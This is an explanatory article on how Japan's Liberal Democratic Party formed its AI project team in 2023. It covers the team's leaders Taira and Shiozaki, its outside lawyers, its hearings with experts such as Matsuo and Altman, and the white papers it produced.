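# The Founding of the LDP's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI in 2023

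## Why did the LDP set up an AI project team in early 2023, and what was it for?

The Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI was a group of legislators in the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's ruling party. It first met on 3 February 2023, about nine weeks after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Masaaki Taira chaired the team, and Akihisa Shiozaki was its secretary-general. Over seven weeks the team held seven hearings, at which outside experts, companies and ministries gave presentations and took questions. In April it published a white paper that called for a new national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI).

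The team belonged to the party and had no legal powers. Its influence depended on how the LDP turns a few members' ideas into party policy, and party policy into government action.

### From project team to government

In the LDP, a project team is a temporary group of legislators who study one subject and write proposals on it. The AI project team worked under the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters), which handles the party's digital policy. The digital headquarters comes under the Policy Research Council, where the LDP examines proposals and approves them as party policy before taking them to the government. The board of the digital headquarters includes the heads of fourteen of the party's policy divisions, from defence to fisheries, so the legislators who follow each ministry are likely to see a proposal on AI.

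One proposal from the same period shows how a team's work moved up through the party. According to the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), or "Digital Nippon 2023", a sister team on digital tools for disaster response met eleven times, discussed an outline on 8 March 2023, approved a draft on 15 March and left the final wording to its chair. The final proposal is dated 28 March. On 16 May the digital headquarters attached it, with the papers of four other teams, to its own yearly recommendations, which were also issued in the Policy Research Council's name. The same hierarchy was still in place in December 2025. The LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent call to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists in its heading the council, the digital headquarters and, at the lowest level, an "AI and web3 subcommittee".

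A project team can invite ministries and companies, question officials and write proposals for the party to adopt, but it cannot pass laws, spend public money or give orders to ministries. Its influence comes from the LDP's position as the ruling party. By long custom, the cabinet clears its bills with the ruling party before submitting them to the Diet, Japan's parliament, so officials have good reason to listen early. The disaster team reported two results that came before its proposal was finished: new guidelines on handling personal information in emergencies and a liaison conference of the ministries involved. The guidelines were not entirely the team's doing, since a government working group had already asked for them in 2021. The team could only request action on most of its other points, and it ended by asking the government to include them in its budget requests.

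### Japan's AI policy before 2023

Until then, government bodies had written Japan's AI strategies. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces those strategies to a tradition of industrial policy under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. On Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's instructions, the government announced its first AI technology strategy in March 2017. Ichikawa writes that its execution "went somewhat astray" because of inconsistent frameworks inside the government. A new advisory body then produced the AI Strategy 2019, which focused on training people and on research. Yearly updates followed, up to the AI Strategy 2022, which shifted the emphasis to using AI in society.

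Ichikawa attributes the repeated revisions to a lack of expertise. Only the economy ministry and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had any knowledge of AI technology, and even theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office, which draws up strategy for the whole government, borrowed most of its AI staff from those two ministries for short periods.

The government generally preferred to regulate AI through soft law (non-binding guidelines and standards) rather than hard law (binding legislation). It published the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" in 2019, and the economy ministry followed with guidelines on applying such principles, revised in January 2022. Binding law did change in individual sectors. In 2020, for example, changes to safety law opened public roads to unmanned vehicles. Ichikawa explains the general preference for soft law by saying that the Japanese public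 worries less than Western publics about future AI threatening humanity, that the country's legal system makes precautionary regulation difficult, and that most Japanese businesses follow official guidance without compulsion.

The strategies themselves also contained little about governance. By Ichikawa's count, 2.5 percent of the sentences in the AI Strategy 2022 dealt with it, against 24 percent in the British strategy, 26 percent on an American government website, and 65 percent in a European Union white paper. The comparison is rough because the American source is a website and the European white paper was largely about regulation.

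By early 2023 the yearly cycle was about to stop. The team wrote in its white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), that the government had no plan for an "AI Strategy 2023" and intended to report progress on AI in one chapter of a broader innovation strategy. Legislators who thought AI was entering a new era had an obvious gap to fill, although the white paper does not make clear whether the founders already knew of it in January.

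The same document gives the team's evidence that Japan was behind:

- In the digital competitiveness ranking that the Swiss business school IMD published in September 2022, Japan came 29th of 63 countries. On some items, including the use of data, it came last.
- Authors in Japan accounted for 1.5 percent of the papers submitted in 2022 to CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. Authors in China accounted for 45 percent and those in the United States for 21 percent.
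- About 21 percent of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44 percent in the United States, according to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency.

None of these figures measures the ability to build systems like ChatGPT. The IMD ranking covers digital competitiveness in general, and CVPR is about images. CVPR is also a little awkward as a choice, because the white paper elsewhere names image recognition as a field where Japanese companies are competitive, though a company may sell good face recognition and publish little. The adoption figures are more relevant to the team's concern with getting AI into use. But all three appear in a text drafted at the end of March, so they are the team's case for its recommendations and only indirect evidence of why the party created it.

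### Two founding dates

The digital headquarters set up five project teams in the 2022–23 cycle and described running teams in five fields as a first attempt. *Digital Nippon 2023* includes a dated list of officers for each team.

| Project team | Date on the list of officers | Distance from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital tools for disaster response | 7 October 2022 | 54 days before |
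| Web3 (blockchain-based internet services) | 27 October 2022 | 34 days before |
| Training of digital specialists | 25 November 2022 | 5 days before |
| Digital security | 25 November 2022 | 5 days before |
| Evolution and implementation of AI | 25 January 2023 | 56 days after |

In its white paper, however, the AI team dated its establishment to 3 February, the day of its first hearing. The 30 March draft and the final version give the same date.

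The party probably chose the officers in January and dated the team's start from its first meeting. The disaster team had a similar gap between its list of officers, dated 7 October, and its first meeting on 26 October. But the date on a list doesn't prove that the officers were appointed that day. The digital headquarters' list is dated 16 February 2023, though that body was already publishing proposals in 2022, so the date may mark a revision. If the AI team's list was also a revision, the party had chosen its first officers even earlier. Either way, the team formally started on 3 February, and by 25 January the party had at least decided who would lead it.

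### Did ChatGPT prompt it?

The technology news outlet DIGITIMES gave the simplest account, which is that the LDP set up the project team because ChatGPT had fed a fear in the party that the government was moving too slowly. The chronology fits this account. *特集︓AIとChatGPT* ("Special Feature: AI and ChatGPT"), a set of slides from February 2023 on the website of Taro Yamada, an officer of the digital headquarters, lists the main events. ChatGPT was released on 30 November, Google was reported on 21 December to have declared a "code red", and Microsoft made a further investment in OpenAI on 23 January. The AI team's list of officers dates from 25 January. Google's rival chatbot Bard and Microsoft's AI-equipped Bing search engine arrived on 6 and 7 February, too late to have influenced the decision.

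ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Researchers had been talking about such models since the summer of 2020, and the Japanese government had heard about them before ChatGPT was released. Yutaka Matsuo, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, described them to a government council on economic policy on 8 March 2022, as Matsuo (2023) reminded the same council a year later. Yet the LDP set up its AI team only after ChatGPT had brought the technology to public attention. According to Matsuo, the chatbot passed 100 million users within two months, at about the time the party was deciding on the team's officers.

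ChatGPT may not have prompted the party to create the team. Four of the five teams existed before ChatGPT, so the digital headquarters was already creating such groups and might have added one on AI anyway. The team's name does not mention chatbots or generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and its first hearing dealt with AI policy in Japan and abroad. The team opens its white paper with the shock of ChatGPT to explain why it wrote the proposal, but does not give that as the party's reason for creating the team.

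The party gave a more confident account a year later in its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), where the team wrote that it had recognised the overwhelming impact of generative AI from the time ChatGPT first became a talking point, in late autumn 2022. The team did not exist then. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the earliest trace of the team is from late January 2023. Individual members may well have seen the technology's importance in December, and the team may have been loosely referring to that. But the claim appears in a passage that calls the first white paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI, and it is weak evidence of what anyone thought in 2022.

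On the present evidence, ChatGPT is very probably why the LDP set up the team when it did and with such urgency. It is unclear whether the party would have had an AI team that year without it. Testimony from the founders would settle more than the timing can, but neither Taira nor Shiozaki explains in the team's white papers who proposed the group or why. No separate account by either of them has surfaced, though one may yet turn up in an interview or a blog post.

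### What the team was for

No founding charter has surfaced either, so the mandate has to come from three other places.

In the team's name, "evolution" (*shinka*) refers to the progress of the technology itself. "Implementation" (*jissō*) is an engineering word that Japanese policy papers also use for bringing a technology into everyday use, and it echoes the aim of the AI Strategy 2022. The name gave the team a broad scope and did not commit it to either promoting or restricting AI.

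In the white paper, the team explained that it had held the hearings to gather information so that it could properly design the measures a "new era" of AI required. It wrote this explanation after it had decided what to propose.

The digital headquarters described the job of all five teams in *Digital Nippon 2023*. They were to follow developments in their fields, draw up proposals and press the government to turn them into policy. The proposals were also meant to show ministries and companies what was coming. The headquarters justified the format by pointing to rapid change in technology, disasters and international security, and it wanted strategies that looked five years ahead. This helps to explain why the AI team worked so quickly. Its proposals would be useful only if they arrived while the government could still change course, and in 2023 Japan was chairing the G7 group of industrial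 democracies, whose ministers and leaders would discuss AI that spring.

Under these texts, the team could set the scope of its own work. It covered subjects ranging from computing power to schools and asked for a new national strategy, an ambitious request from a group whose only formal task was to make suggestions.

### From the ministries to the politicians?

The business daily Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun, as relayed by DIGITIMES, saw the team's creation as a shift in leadership of AI strategy from Kasumigaseki, the Tokyo district where the ministries have their offices, to Nagatacho, where the Diet and the prime minister's residence stand. In the past, the executive had proposed policies and the Diet had reviewed them. This time politicians made the proposal, which set a precedent.

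DIGITIMES relayed the newspaper's report carelessly. It mistook experts who spoke at the hearings for members of the team, and it called ChatGPT a startup. It also described Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, as a professor at the University of Tokyo. (It probably meant Matsuo, who did address the team.) The newspaper's original wording may have been more guarded than the DIGITIMES version.

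The claim does not hold for digital policy in general. The digital headquarters traces its history to a 2001 party committee and has published recommendations every year since 2010. In June 2020, when it was still a special committee, it proposed creating a Digital Agency to lead the digitisation of government. The Diet passed the necessary laws in May 2021, and the agency opened that September.

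LDP politicians sometimes went beyond making proposals. Through a cross-party group in which the LDP played the central role, legislators wrote and passed a basic law on cybersecurity in 2014 and another on the use of public and private data in 2016. The group also drafted bills in 2018, 2019 and 2020 that never became law, but the party says they prepared the ground for laws the government submitted in 2019 and 2021. The party tells this history to its own advantage, and a proposal that comes before a law did not necessarily cause it. Still, politicians were plainly setting out digital policy long before 2023.

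The newspaper had a better case on AI strategy alone. Councils inside the government had produced the strategies of 2017, 2019 and 2022. In 2023 the ministries were not preparing a new strategy, and a party team wrote down what one should contain. Politicians had been involved before, though, since the 2017 strategy began with an order from Abe, then the leader of the LDP. The AI team also began its first hearing by asking officials of the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency to explain existing policy. Legislators had taken the initiative, but they still relied on the ministries for information and would need them to carry out the team's proposals.

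## Who led the team, and who belonged to it?

Most of the legislators on the AI project team already helped run the LDP's digital policy. *Digital Nippon 2023* names the team's fourteen officers in a list dated 25 January 2023. All but Kenichiro Ueno were also officers of the digital headquarters. Nine sat on at least one of the other four project teams, and two of the deputies, Hideto Kawasaki and Junichi Kanda, served on four of the five.

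| Post | Holder | What the post usually involves |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser (*komon*) | Kisaburo Tokai | Gives advice and political backing as a senior figure |
| Chair (*zacho*) | Masaaki Taira | Presides over meetings and answers for the proposals |
| Acting chair (*zacho dairi*) | Kenichiro Ueno | Stands in when the chair is away |
| Vice-chairs (*fuku-zacho*) | Takao Ochi, Yoshihiro Seki, Toshiharu Furukawa | Support the chair and help to win agreement in the party |
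| *Kanjicho* | Keitaro Ohno | Manages the team's business among the legislators |
| Secretary-general (*jimukyokucho*) | Akihisa Shiozaki | Runs the secretariat, which arranges hearings and organises the drafting |
| Deputy secretaries-general (*jimukyoku jicho*) | Hideto Kawasaki, Junichi Kanda, Shin Tsuchida, Shojiro Hiranuma, Susumu Yamaguchi, Ken Akamatsu | Share the secretariat's work |

The list gives only the officers' names and titles, so the duties in the table are based on general party practice. It does not include every member. LDP policy meetings are generally open to any of the party's legislators, so others could attend and speak.

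The AI team had an adviser, an acting chair and a *kanjicho*, posts that none of the other four teams had. The party may have wanted senior figures to back its work on AI, or it may have had more people to find posts for.

Some officers had relevant backgrounds. Tokai had been minister for education and science, and Furukawa is a doctor and a lawyer. Akamatsu was a professional manga artist before he entered the upper house in 2022, so he had a direct interest in how AI image generators use artists' work. Tokai went on to chair the Policy Research Council from December 2023, and Furukawa became Minister for Digital Transformation on 17 September 2026. Seki became education minister the same day, according to IANS's *Japanese PM Takaichi reshuffles cabinet, retains key ministers* (2026).

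### Two posts that can both be "secretary-general"

Shiozaki's title, *jimukyokucho*, means the head of a secretariat. It has no fixed English equivalent and is translated as "secretary-general", "head of the secretariat" or "executive director". He also held a lower post in the parent body, as one of twelve deputy secretaries-general of the digital headquarters. An English source that calls him a deputy may therefore be correct about that post but not about his role on the AI team.

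Ohno's title causes a different problem, because translating it in the usual way gives Ohno the same English title as an official of the whole party. The LDP's *kanjicho* manages its elections and money under the party president, and English-language media normally call that person the party's secretary-general.

The ambiguity has persisted since the team ended. The English article *Japan's Ruling Party Launches On-Chain Finance Task Force* (Kim, 2026) gives Hideki Murai, an officer of a newer LDP project team, the title "secretary-general", which could refer to either of the two posts.

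### Taira and Shiozaki

Taira has sat in the House of Representatives since 2005. He ran the LDP's internet media bureau and its information and research bureau, and by February 2023 he was one of three acting heads of the digital headquarters under Takuya Hirai. His recent policy work was mostly on blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. He chaired an LDP team on non-fungible tokens (unique digital items recorded on a blockchain), which published a white paper in March 2022, and then the web3 team. Kim dates Taira's leadership on web3 from 2023, but the party's list of officers shows that he was chairing the web3 team by 27 October 2022.

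Shiozaki was much newer to the Diet, having won his seat in October 2021. He had practised law at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, one of Japan's largest law firms. Within about fifteen months of his election, he was running the secretariats of two project teams.

The white paper that Taira and Shiozaki oversaw is the best guide to their views on AI in early 2023. In it, the team called foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, a possible trigger for economic growth, and warned that more powerful AI could bring greater risks to society. The paper was a collective position drafted with outside help, so we cannot tell from it how far the two men agreed or which of them pressed for what. Taira's own announcement that spring was about procedure. He welcomed the news that the AI and web3 papers were "now LDP policies", according to a machine-translated post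 preserved in nishio's online notes, *AI web3 White Paper*.

Taira was later Minister for Digital Transformation, from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025. He was in charge of the Digital Agency, whose officials had briefed his team at its first hearing. He then returned to party work. T4I's programme for *AI & Blockchain*, a 2026 conference session, describes him as chair of the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee and as the leader of Japan's national cybersecurity strategy. The second description probably overstates his role, since he had left the cabinet by then and presumably worked on cybersecurity within the party.

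Shiozaki became parliamentary vice-minister for health, labour and welfare in September 2023, a junior post he held for about a year. He also kept working on blockchain. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, named him in an undated report as leader of a party working group that succeeded the web3 team. He presented the group as continuing the reforms that the team had pursued since 2022.

### What the AI team took from the web3 team

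Six of the AI team's fourteen officers were also among the web3 team's twelve, and all six held the same post in both. Taira was chair, Ochi vice-chair and Shiozaki secretary-general, while Kawasaki, Kanda and Tsuchida were deputies. The web3 list is about three months older, so the core of the AI team had already worked together.

These two teams were also the only ones of the five under the digital headquarters to call their main product a "white paper". The other three wrote "recommendations" (*teigen*). Both white papers used the English loanword *howaito pepa* rather than *hakusho*, the usual Japanese word for a ministry's annual report.

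Each team consulted specialists, had help from outside experts, and turned the results into practical requests to the government. The web3 team, for example, wanted the government to stop taxing companies each year on the market value of other firms' tokens, unless they held the tokens for short-term trading. It proposed several ways to make the change and insisted that it happen that year. The AI team's white paper ended each topic with a list of requests, including pilot projects in government offices and guidance for schools.

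The case for a borrowed method rests on the teams' shared people and format, since neither team said that one had copied the other. Taira supported it later, when he told a conference in the spring of 2026, "Every year, we create a new technology project team," as quoted by the website Washinmura (2026). The site also notes that the timetable is an advantage, because party teams publish between late April and May, shortly before the government issues its growth strategy and basic policies in June.

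Taira's newest team, on AI and blockchain-based finance, has the same design. It first met in March 2026 and planned a white paper that would feed into the party's growth strategy and the government's annual fiscal guidelines. Kim reports that Taira persuaded Seiji Kihara, a former finance ministry official, to chair it. Taira had also remarked that the team's creation would make the finance ministry and the financial regulator "feel the pressure". His remark suggests that a project team can influence ministries without legal powers, although he made it three years after the AI team started and about a different subject.

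The method probably suited web3 better than AI. Much of the web3 team's work concerned particular rules on tax, accounting and the screening of tokens, where a specialist could identify the provision that needed changing. Japan's difficulties with AI included a shortage of computing power and usable data, which no change to a single rule would fix. This may be one reason the AI team asked for a new national strategy as well as narrower measures.

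### The outside working group

Legislators did not write the AI white paper alone. In the draft of 30 March 2023, the team thanked a working group of outside specialists for a great deal of help in sorting out the issues and in the writing itself. An annex lists five people:

- Hiroyuki Sanbe, a lawyer at Atsumi & Sakai
- Jun Okada, a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto
- Keiji Tonomura, a lawyer at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu
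- Masaharu Koyano, a lawyer who acted as the group's secretariat
- Takuya Kudo of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company

The English version of the white paper names the four lawyers but not Kudo. The final Japanese version, attached to *Digital Nippon 2023* in May, still lists him, so he had not dropped out between the draft and the final text. His omission from the English version could be deliberate or a mistake.

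The annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) includes an "Atsushi Okada" from Jun Okada's law firm. This is almost certainly the same man, since the character for his given name can be read as either Jun or Atsushi.

Sanbe's law firm, Atsumi & Sakai, credited his group with a larger role than the project team did. The firm's website lists him as an author of the *AI White Paper* (2023) and the project team as its publisher, and it refers to recommendations "made by Mr. Sanbe's working group". The firm has a commercial reason to advertise its influence on national policy. But the team also acknowledged help with the writing, so the two accounts differ mainly in how much credit they give the outsiders.

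The team wanted to set out its own strategy, and bringing in lawyers gave it expertise independent of the ministries. Members of the Diet have small staffs, and ministry officials usually do the detailed drafting in Japanese policymaking. If the team had relied on those officials, the people whose work it wanted to change would have helped write the text. Lawyers who work on technology also know which existing rules hinder companies and how other countries regulate.

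But the lawyers were not independent of business. Large commercial law firms advise companies on technology and regulation, and McKinsey sells advice to companies and governments. The annex lists the members' affiliations but not their clients, any payment they received, or the passages they wrote, and the white paper does not explain how the team chose them. Tonomura came from Shiozaki's old firm, which may have made the introduction easier. The team's work also touched the lawyers' own profession, since its third hearing included an association of companies that sell AI for reviewing contracts.

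None of this proves that clients shaped the recommendations. The white paper asked for quicker deregulation and more public support for AI, which companies would welcome, but it also asked the government to consider binding law on serious human rights abuses, national security and interference in democracy. The group's narrow membership was a clearer weakness. It had four lawyers and a consultant, but nobody from a university, a trade union or a consumer organisation. The legislators could correct for this by hearing from other people, and they took responsibility for the final text, but a small circle of professionals had done the first sorting of the issues.

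The LDP kept the arrangement and widened it somewhat. By 2026 the AI and web3 subcommittee had a working group of seven, including a professor, a think-tank researcher and a former vice-minister at the Digital Agency. Four members were lawyers, including Tonomura and, on the likely reading of his name, Okada.

### Guests who were not members

Joichi Ito and Hiroaki Kitano belonged to neither the team nor its working group. DIGITIMES reported that both had "joined" the project team, but the white paper lists them only as speakers at hearings. Ito, who headed a research centre at the Chiba Institute of Technology, spoke on 3 March 2023, and Kitano, of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, spoke on 14 March. DIGITIMES also reported that a University of Tokyo professor, whom it misnamed, had joined. Whether it meant Yutaka Matsuo or Koichi Hashida, he was not a member either, as both addressed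 the team as guests.

DIGITIMES based an argument on this mistake, saying that the project team mattered to the AI industry mainly because its supposed members could "propose specific demands from the industry side". Guests who spoke at a hearing had no control over what the team did with their advice, although they could make demands. The team did quote Kitano in the opening pages of its white paper. Only Sanbe appears both on the list of speakers and in the working group. He addressed the first hearing on 3 February and then helped to prepare the white paper.

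## Which experts and companies did the team hear, and what did it take from them?

The AI project team had a full draft of its white paper a week after its last hearing. The draft ends with a list of all seven hearings.

| Date (2023) | Theme | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
| 17 February | Japan's strategy in the new era of AI | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
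| 22 February | Regulation in the new era of AI | An association of AI contract-review companies; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | AI's progress and problems; risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koichi Hashida, University of Tokyo |
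| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

The list gives themes and names but not what anyone said. The best evidence of what was said is Matsuo's slides and three remarks that the team quoted in its white paper. For the other hearings, one can only compare the theme with what the team later wrote, and a match may be a coincidence.

In its white paper, the team compared Japan's voluntary guidelines with the European Union's bill, which sorted AI risks into four classes, and with legislation in the United States and China. It warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated if the country's rules differed too much from those abroad. Sanbe may have supplied some of this at the opening hearing on 3 February, but he also belonged to the outside working group, so it is impossible to separate his testimony from his drafting.

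### Matsuo's slides

Matsuo spoke on 17 February. In *AIの進化と日本の戦略* (2023), or "The Evolution of AI and Japan's Strategy", he began with the technology, stressing the "scaling law", by which a language model improves as it gets more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Companies had therefore entered what he called a war of scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022.

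In Matsuo's view, ChatGPT's size mattered, but so did the attention OpenAI had paid to how it behaved. People wrote sample answers for it to learn from and then ranked its own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it to give answers people preferred. This made the chatbot safe enough for the general public, who found uses for it that surprised even researchers.

Matsuo wrote that people had discovered one new use after another. The team's white paper repeats this almost word for word, with "discovered" in quotation marks and no credit to him. Several of its examples, such as correcting text, summarising it and suggesting ideas, are also in his slides. The paper's subtitle, "Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI", adds only the word "national" to the theme of that day's hearing, though the team had presumably chosen the theme before he spoke.

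The team credited Matsuo with one remark, that there was a high possibility of an effect on almost all white-collar work. He made the point twice on the same slide, and the team used the blunter version. In the other, he wrote of "some kind of" effect and guessed that people would notice changes around them within two or three years. He was thinking of search engines that might disappear, office software that would no longer need people to type everything themselves, and specialised chatbots for law, accounting and medicine. He did not forecast mass unemployment in either version.

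### Three quotations and a mistranslation

The team put Matsuo's remark on the first page of its argument, alongside remarks by Ataka and Kitano. Ataka, a professor and a strategist at the internet company Z Holdings, foresaw an age in which people would make full use of machines and content would appear without limit. Kitano said on 14 March that something comparable to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet was happening before their eyes at explosive speed.

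All three remarks are about the size of the change rather than what the government should do. They gave the legislators some expert support for their claim that a new era had begun. The Japanese summary begins with them, before any figures on Japan's position.

The full English translation of the white paper wrongly presents the three men as members of the project team. The Japanese text calls them *shikisha*, or experts, whom the team had questioned at its meetings. The party's English summary, *The AI White Paper* (2023), avoids this mistake by giving only their names and posts. It makes a smaller one by leaving the people who work the machines out of Ataka's remark, which it translates as "From now on 'machines' will be creating an infinite amount of content".

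### Regulation, risk and computing power

Japanese law reserves most paid legal work for lawyers, so the contract-review companies whose association spoke on 22 February had an interest in knowing what their software could legally do. In the white paper, the team complained that new AI businesses often ran into vested interests. It wanted the government to speed up two existing procedures, one that lets a company ask in advance whether a planned service is legal and another that allows trials under relaxed rules. The team did not mention contract review there, but its 2024 white paper named legal services and medicine as fields where the law restricted what AI companies could offer.

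The Digital Agency probably appeared the second time to discuss "analogue" regulations, which require paper documents, visual inspection or a person on site. The agency was searching Japanese law for such rules at the time, and the team hoped that tests of AI would show which ones the government could drop.

On 3 March Joichi Ito spoke about AI's progress and problems, and Oshiba about risk and governance. The team later warned of biased data, convincing fakes and the "plausible lies" that language models produce, but it credited neither man, and many people were already discussing those risks. The influence of Oshiba's company, Robust Intelligence, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, is easier to trace. It returned in July 2023 to talk about third-party certification of AI, and in April 2024 the team asked Japan's new AI Safety Institute to study how such audits should work. Robust Intelligence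 would benefit from them because it sells testing, although many people with nothing to sell also want independent audits.

The hearing on 14 March was about data and computing power, which each have their own section in the white paper. The team wrote that a foundation model's performance rises sharply once its training uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Few organisations could supply that much computing power. A single training run could last months, and a good model needed repeated attempts. The team therefore asked for a national resource that companies and public bodies could share, and gave an existing public cloud service for AI research as an example. Nishikawa, whose company develops AI in Tokyo, may have made the same case, but the team cited only "recent research" for the figures.

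Microsoft Japan spoke on 17 March in a session whose title described ChatGPT as the creation of "OpenAI and Microsoft", though Microsoft was an investor rather than the developer. Hashida spoke the same day about personal AI, a subject that the draft white paper mentions only in its list of hearings.

On 23 March the team heard its last speaker, Ren Ito, chief operating officer of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. A week later, the team wrote that foreign image generators depicted Japan badly because they had been trained on too little Japanese material. Its English summary illustrated the problem with pictures made from the prompt "Shrines of Japan". The team may have learned of the problem from Ito, but it could also have heard about it from anyone who had tried one of these tools.

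### Could Japan build its own model?

The team wrote that many of the experts it consulted, at the hearings and elsewhere, agreed that foreign companies were so far ahead in foundation models that Japan could not easily develop a competitive one in the short term with its own resources alone. The team recommended making active use of foreign platforms while continuing to invest in basic research at home.

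Matsuo had offered the legislators three strategies, in a different order:

- **Build a large language model.** Several tens of billions of yen would be enough to make something similar to ChatGPT, he estimated, though its rivals would have moved further ahead in the meantime. He thought this a cheap ticket into the contest, but one that would not be on sale for long.
- **Build services on foreign models.** Japanese companies could adapt ChatGPT and similar systems for the home market. He considered this the least that Japan should do, but it meant paying fees to the foreign owners indefinitely, as app developers do to Apple.
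- **Encourage people to use the technology.** Many Japanese organisations had been slow to adopt digital tools, and software that takes instructions in ordinary language might let them skip a stage, as parts of Africa adopted mobile phones without ever having landlines.

The team and Matsuo differed on priorities but did not flatly disagree. He called building a model a hard fight, and the team qualified its position with the words "short term" and "alone". Matsuo put building first and gave a price, which the team left out. It did report that the United States planned to spend about 340 billion yen on computing and data for AI, and Britain about 145 billion yen on computing, with a language model in mind. Next to those sums, Matsuo's price could look like a bargain or like too little to compete.

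The claim that experts agreed is hard to check because the team did not name them. Some of its guests also had an interest in the answer. Microsoft, for example, stood to gain if Japan relied on foreign platforms.

Shiozaki defended a similar position at a conference that summer. CNET Japan's headline quoted him as saying "We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore" about a Japanese ChatGPT, according to a machine-translated page by nishio, *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*. The *Yamato* was a giant warship that Japan's navy built just as aircraft were making battleships obsolete. By April 2024, several Japanese companies and research institutes had released their own language models. The team welcomed this but still considered the United States ahead in large general-purpose models, so the experts' short-term judgement had held up.

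### Sam Altman's visit

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited LDP headquarters on 10 April 2023, eleven days after the date on the draft. The team later listed the meeting, on using ChatGPT and other AI, as the first of a new series of sessions. Komiya and Sugiyama (2023) reported for Reuters that Altman hoped Japan, as a geopolitical power, would play a role in adopting AI and making rules for it.

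Altman, on his first foreign trip since ChatGPT's launch, met separately with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida the same day. They discussed the technology's progress and benefits, and its risks to privacy and copyright. According to the Taipei Times, they also discussed how to limit its harms. Altman told reporters afterwards that OpenAI was considering an office in Japan and wanted to improve its models for the Japanese language and culture.

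The government was more cautious than the party team. Italy had just temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, and Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno said that Japan would consider using such tools in government if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. Three days earlier, Taro Kono, the minister for digital policy, had said that public offices could hardly adopt ChatGPT soon because it generated false information. The team's draft asked ministries to start several pilot projects immediately, such as using AI to draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet. Altman was selling a product, so the team's approach was bound to suit him better.

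Altman's interest in Japanese language and culture also matched a request already in the team's draft, that Japan supply data to foreign as well as domestic models so that they would learn more about the country. The idea therefore did not originate at the meeting on 10 April. The wording changed from "Japanese-language data" in the draft to the broader "Japan-related data" in the final Japanese summary. Altman's visit may have prompted the change, but the draft had already discussed pictures and culture, so an editor could have made it for consistency.

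OpenAI opened its Japanese office the following year and released a version of its GPT-4 model adapted to Japanese. It cited the city of Yokosuka, which had given almost all its employees access to ChatGPT, as a satisfied customer. City representatives had also spoken to the project team in June 2023.

### Thirty-three more sessions

The team held 33 sessions between Altman's visit and 21 March 2024, and they were more frequent before its deadlines. It held twelve in the six months to 10 October, then seven between 8 November and 7 December, around the time of an urgent proposal to the government. It held the other fourteen in the eight weeks to 21 March, shortly before the 2024 white paper came out.

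The team wrote that it had exchanged views with more than 80 experts over the year. Its list contains about 95 appearances by people and organisations, about a third of them by ministries and other national bodies. To reach 80, the team must have counted officials as experts or counted several people from the same delegation.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, presented his company's AI strategy on 4 December 2023. Google, Amazon's cloud business and Meta also sent speakers. Banks and insurers described how they used AI, and three sessions included local governments' experience with it.

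Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appeared with Matsuo on 7 March 2024 to discuss government policy for advanced AI systems. In its 2024 white paper, dated five weeks later, the team reported a warning by experts around the world that humans might lose control of a future AI with general abilities, with catastrophic results. Bengio is a prominent proponent of that view, so the session may have been one reason the team included it.

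Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, briefed the team on Western information law on 31 January 2024. On 16 February he returned with four lawyers to present a draft AI law he had helped write. The Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024) describes it as a private proposal aimed at especially powerful generative models.

The LDP has continued to use quotations much as it used the three in 2023. On an opening page of the summary of its 2026 white paper, it quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who told a party hearing that the upheaval so far was only a prologue.

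### Who was in the room

The team heard fourteen presentations at its seven hearings in early 2023. Companies and their association gave six, academics four, government bodies three and a lawyer one. Two of the academics also had company ties, so people with such ties gave eight of the fourteen presentations. Matsuo's slides list a seat on the board of SoftBank Group, and Ataka also worked for Z Holdings, which belonged to the same group.

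The party had set out to form its own view, but several of its guests were already advising the government. The June 2018 minutes of the panel on human-centred AI principles list Kitano as vice-chair and Ataka as a member. Matsuo, who advised the government's council on economic policy, gave it a paper on ChatGPT the day before the date on the team's draft. In May, Matsuo chaired the government's new AI Strategy Council and Kitano joined it, according to the council's first paper on AI issues. By November 2025, Ren Ito had joined them on a government panel on AI strategy.

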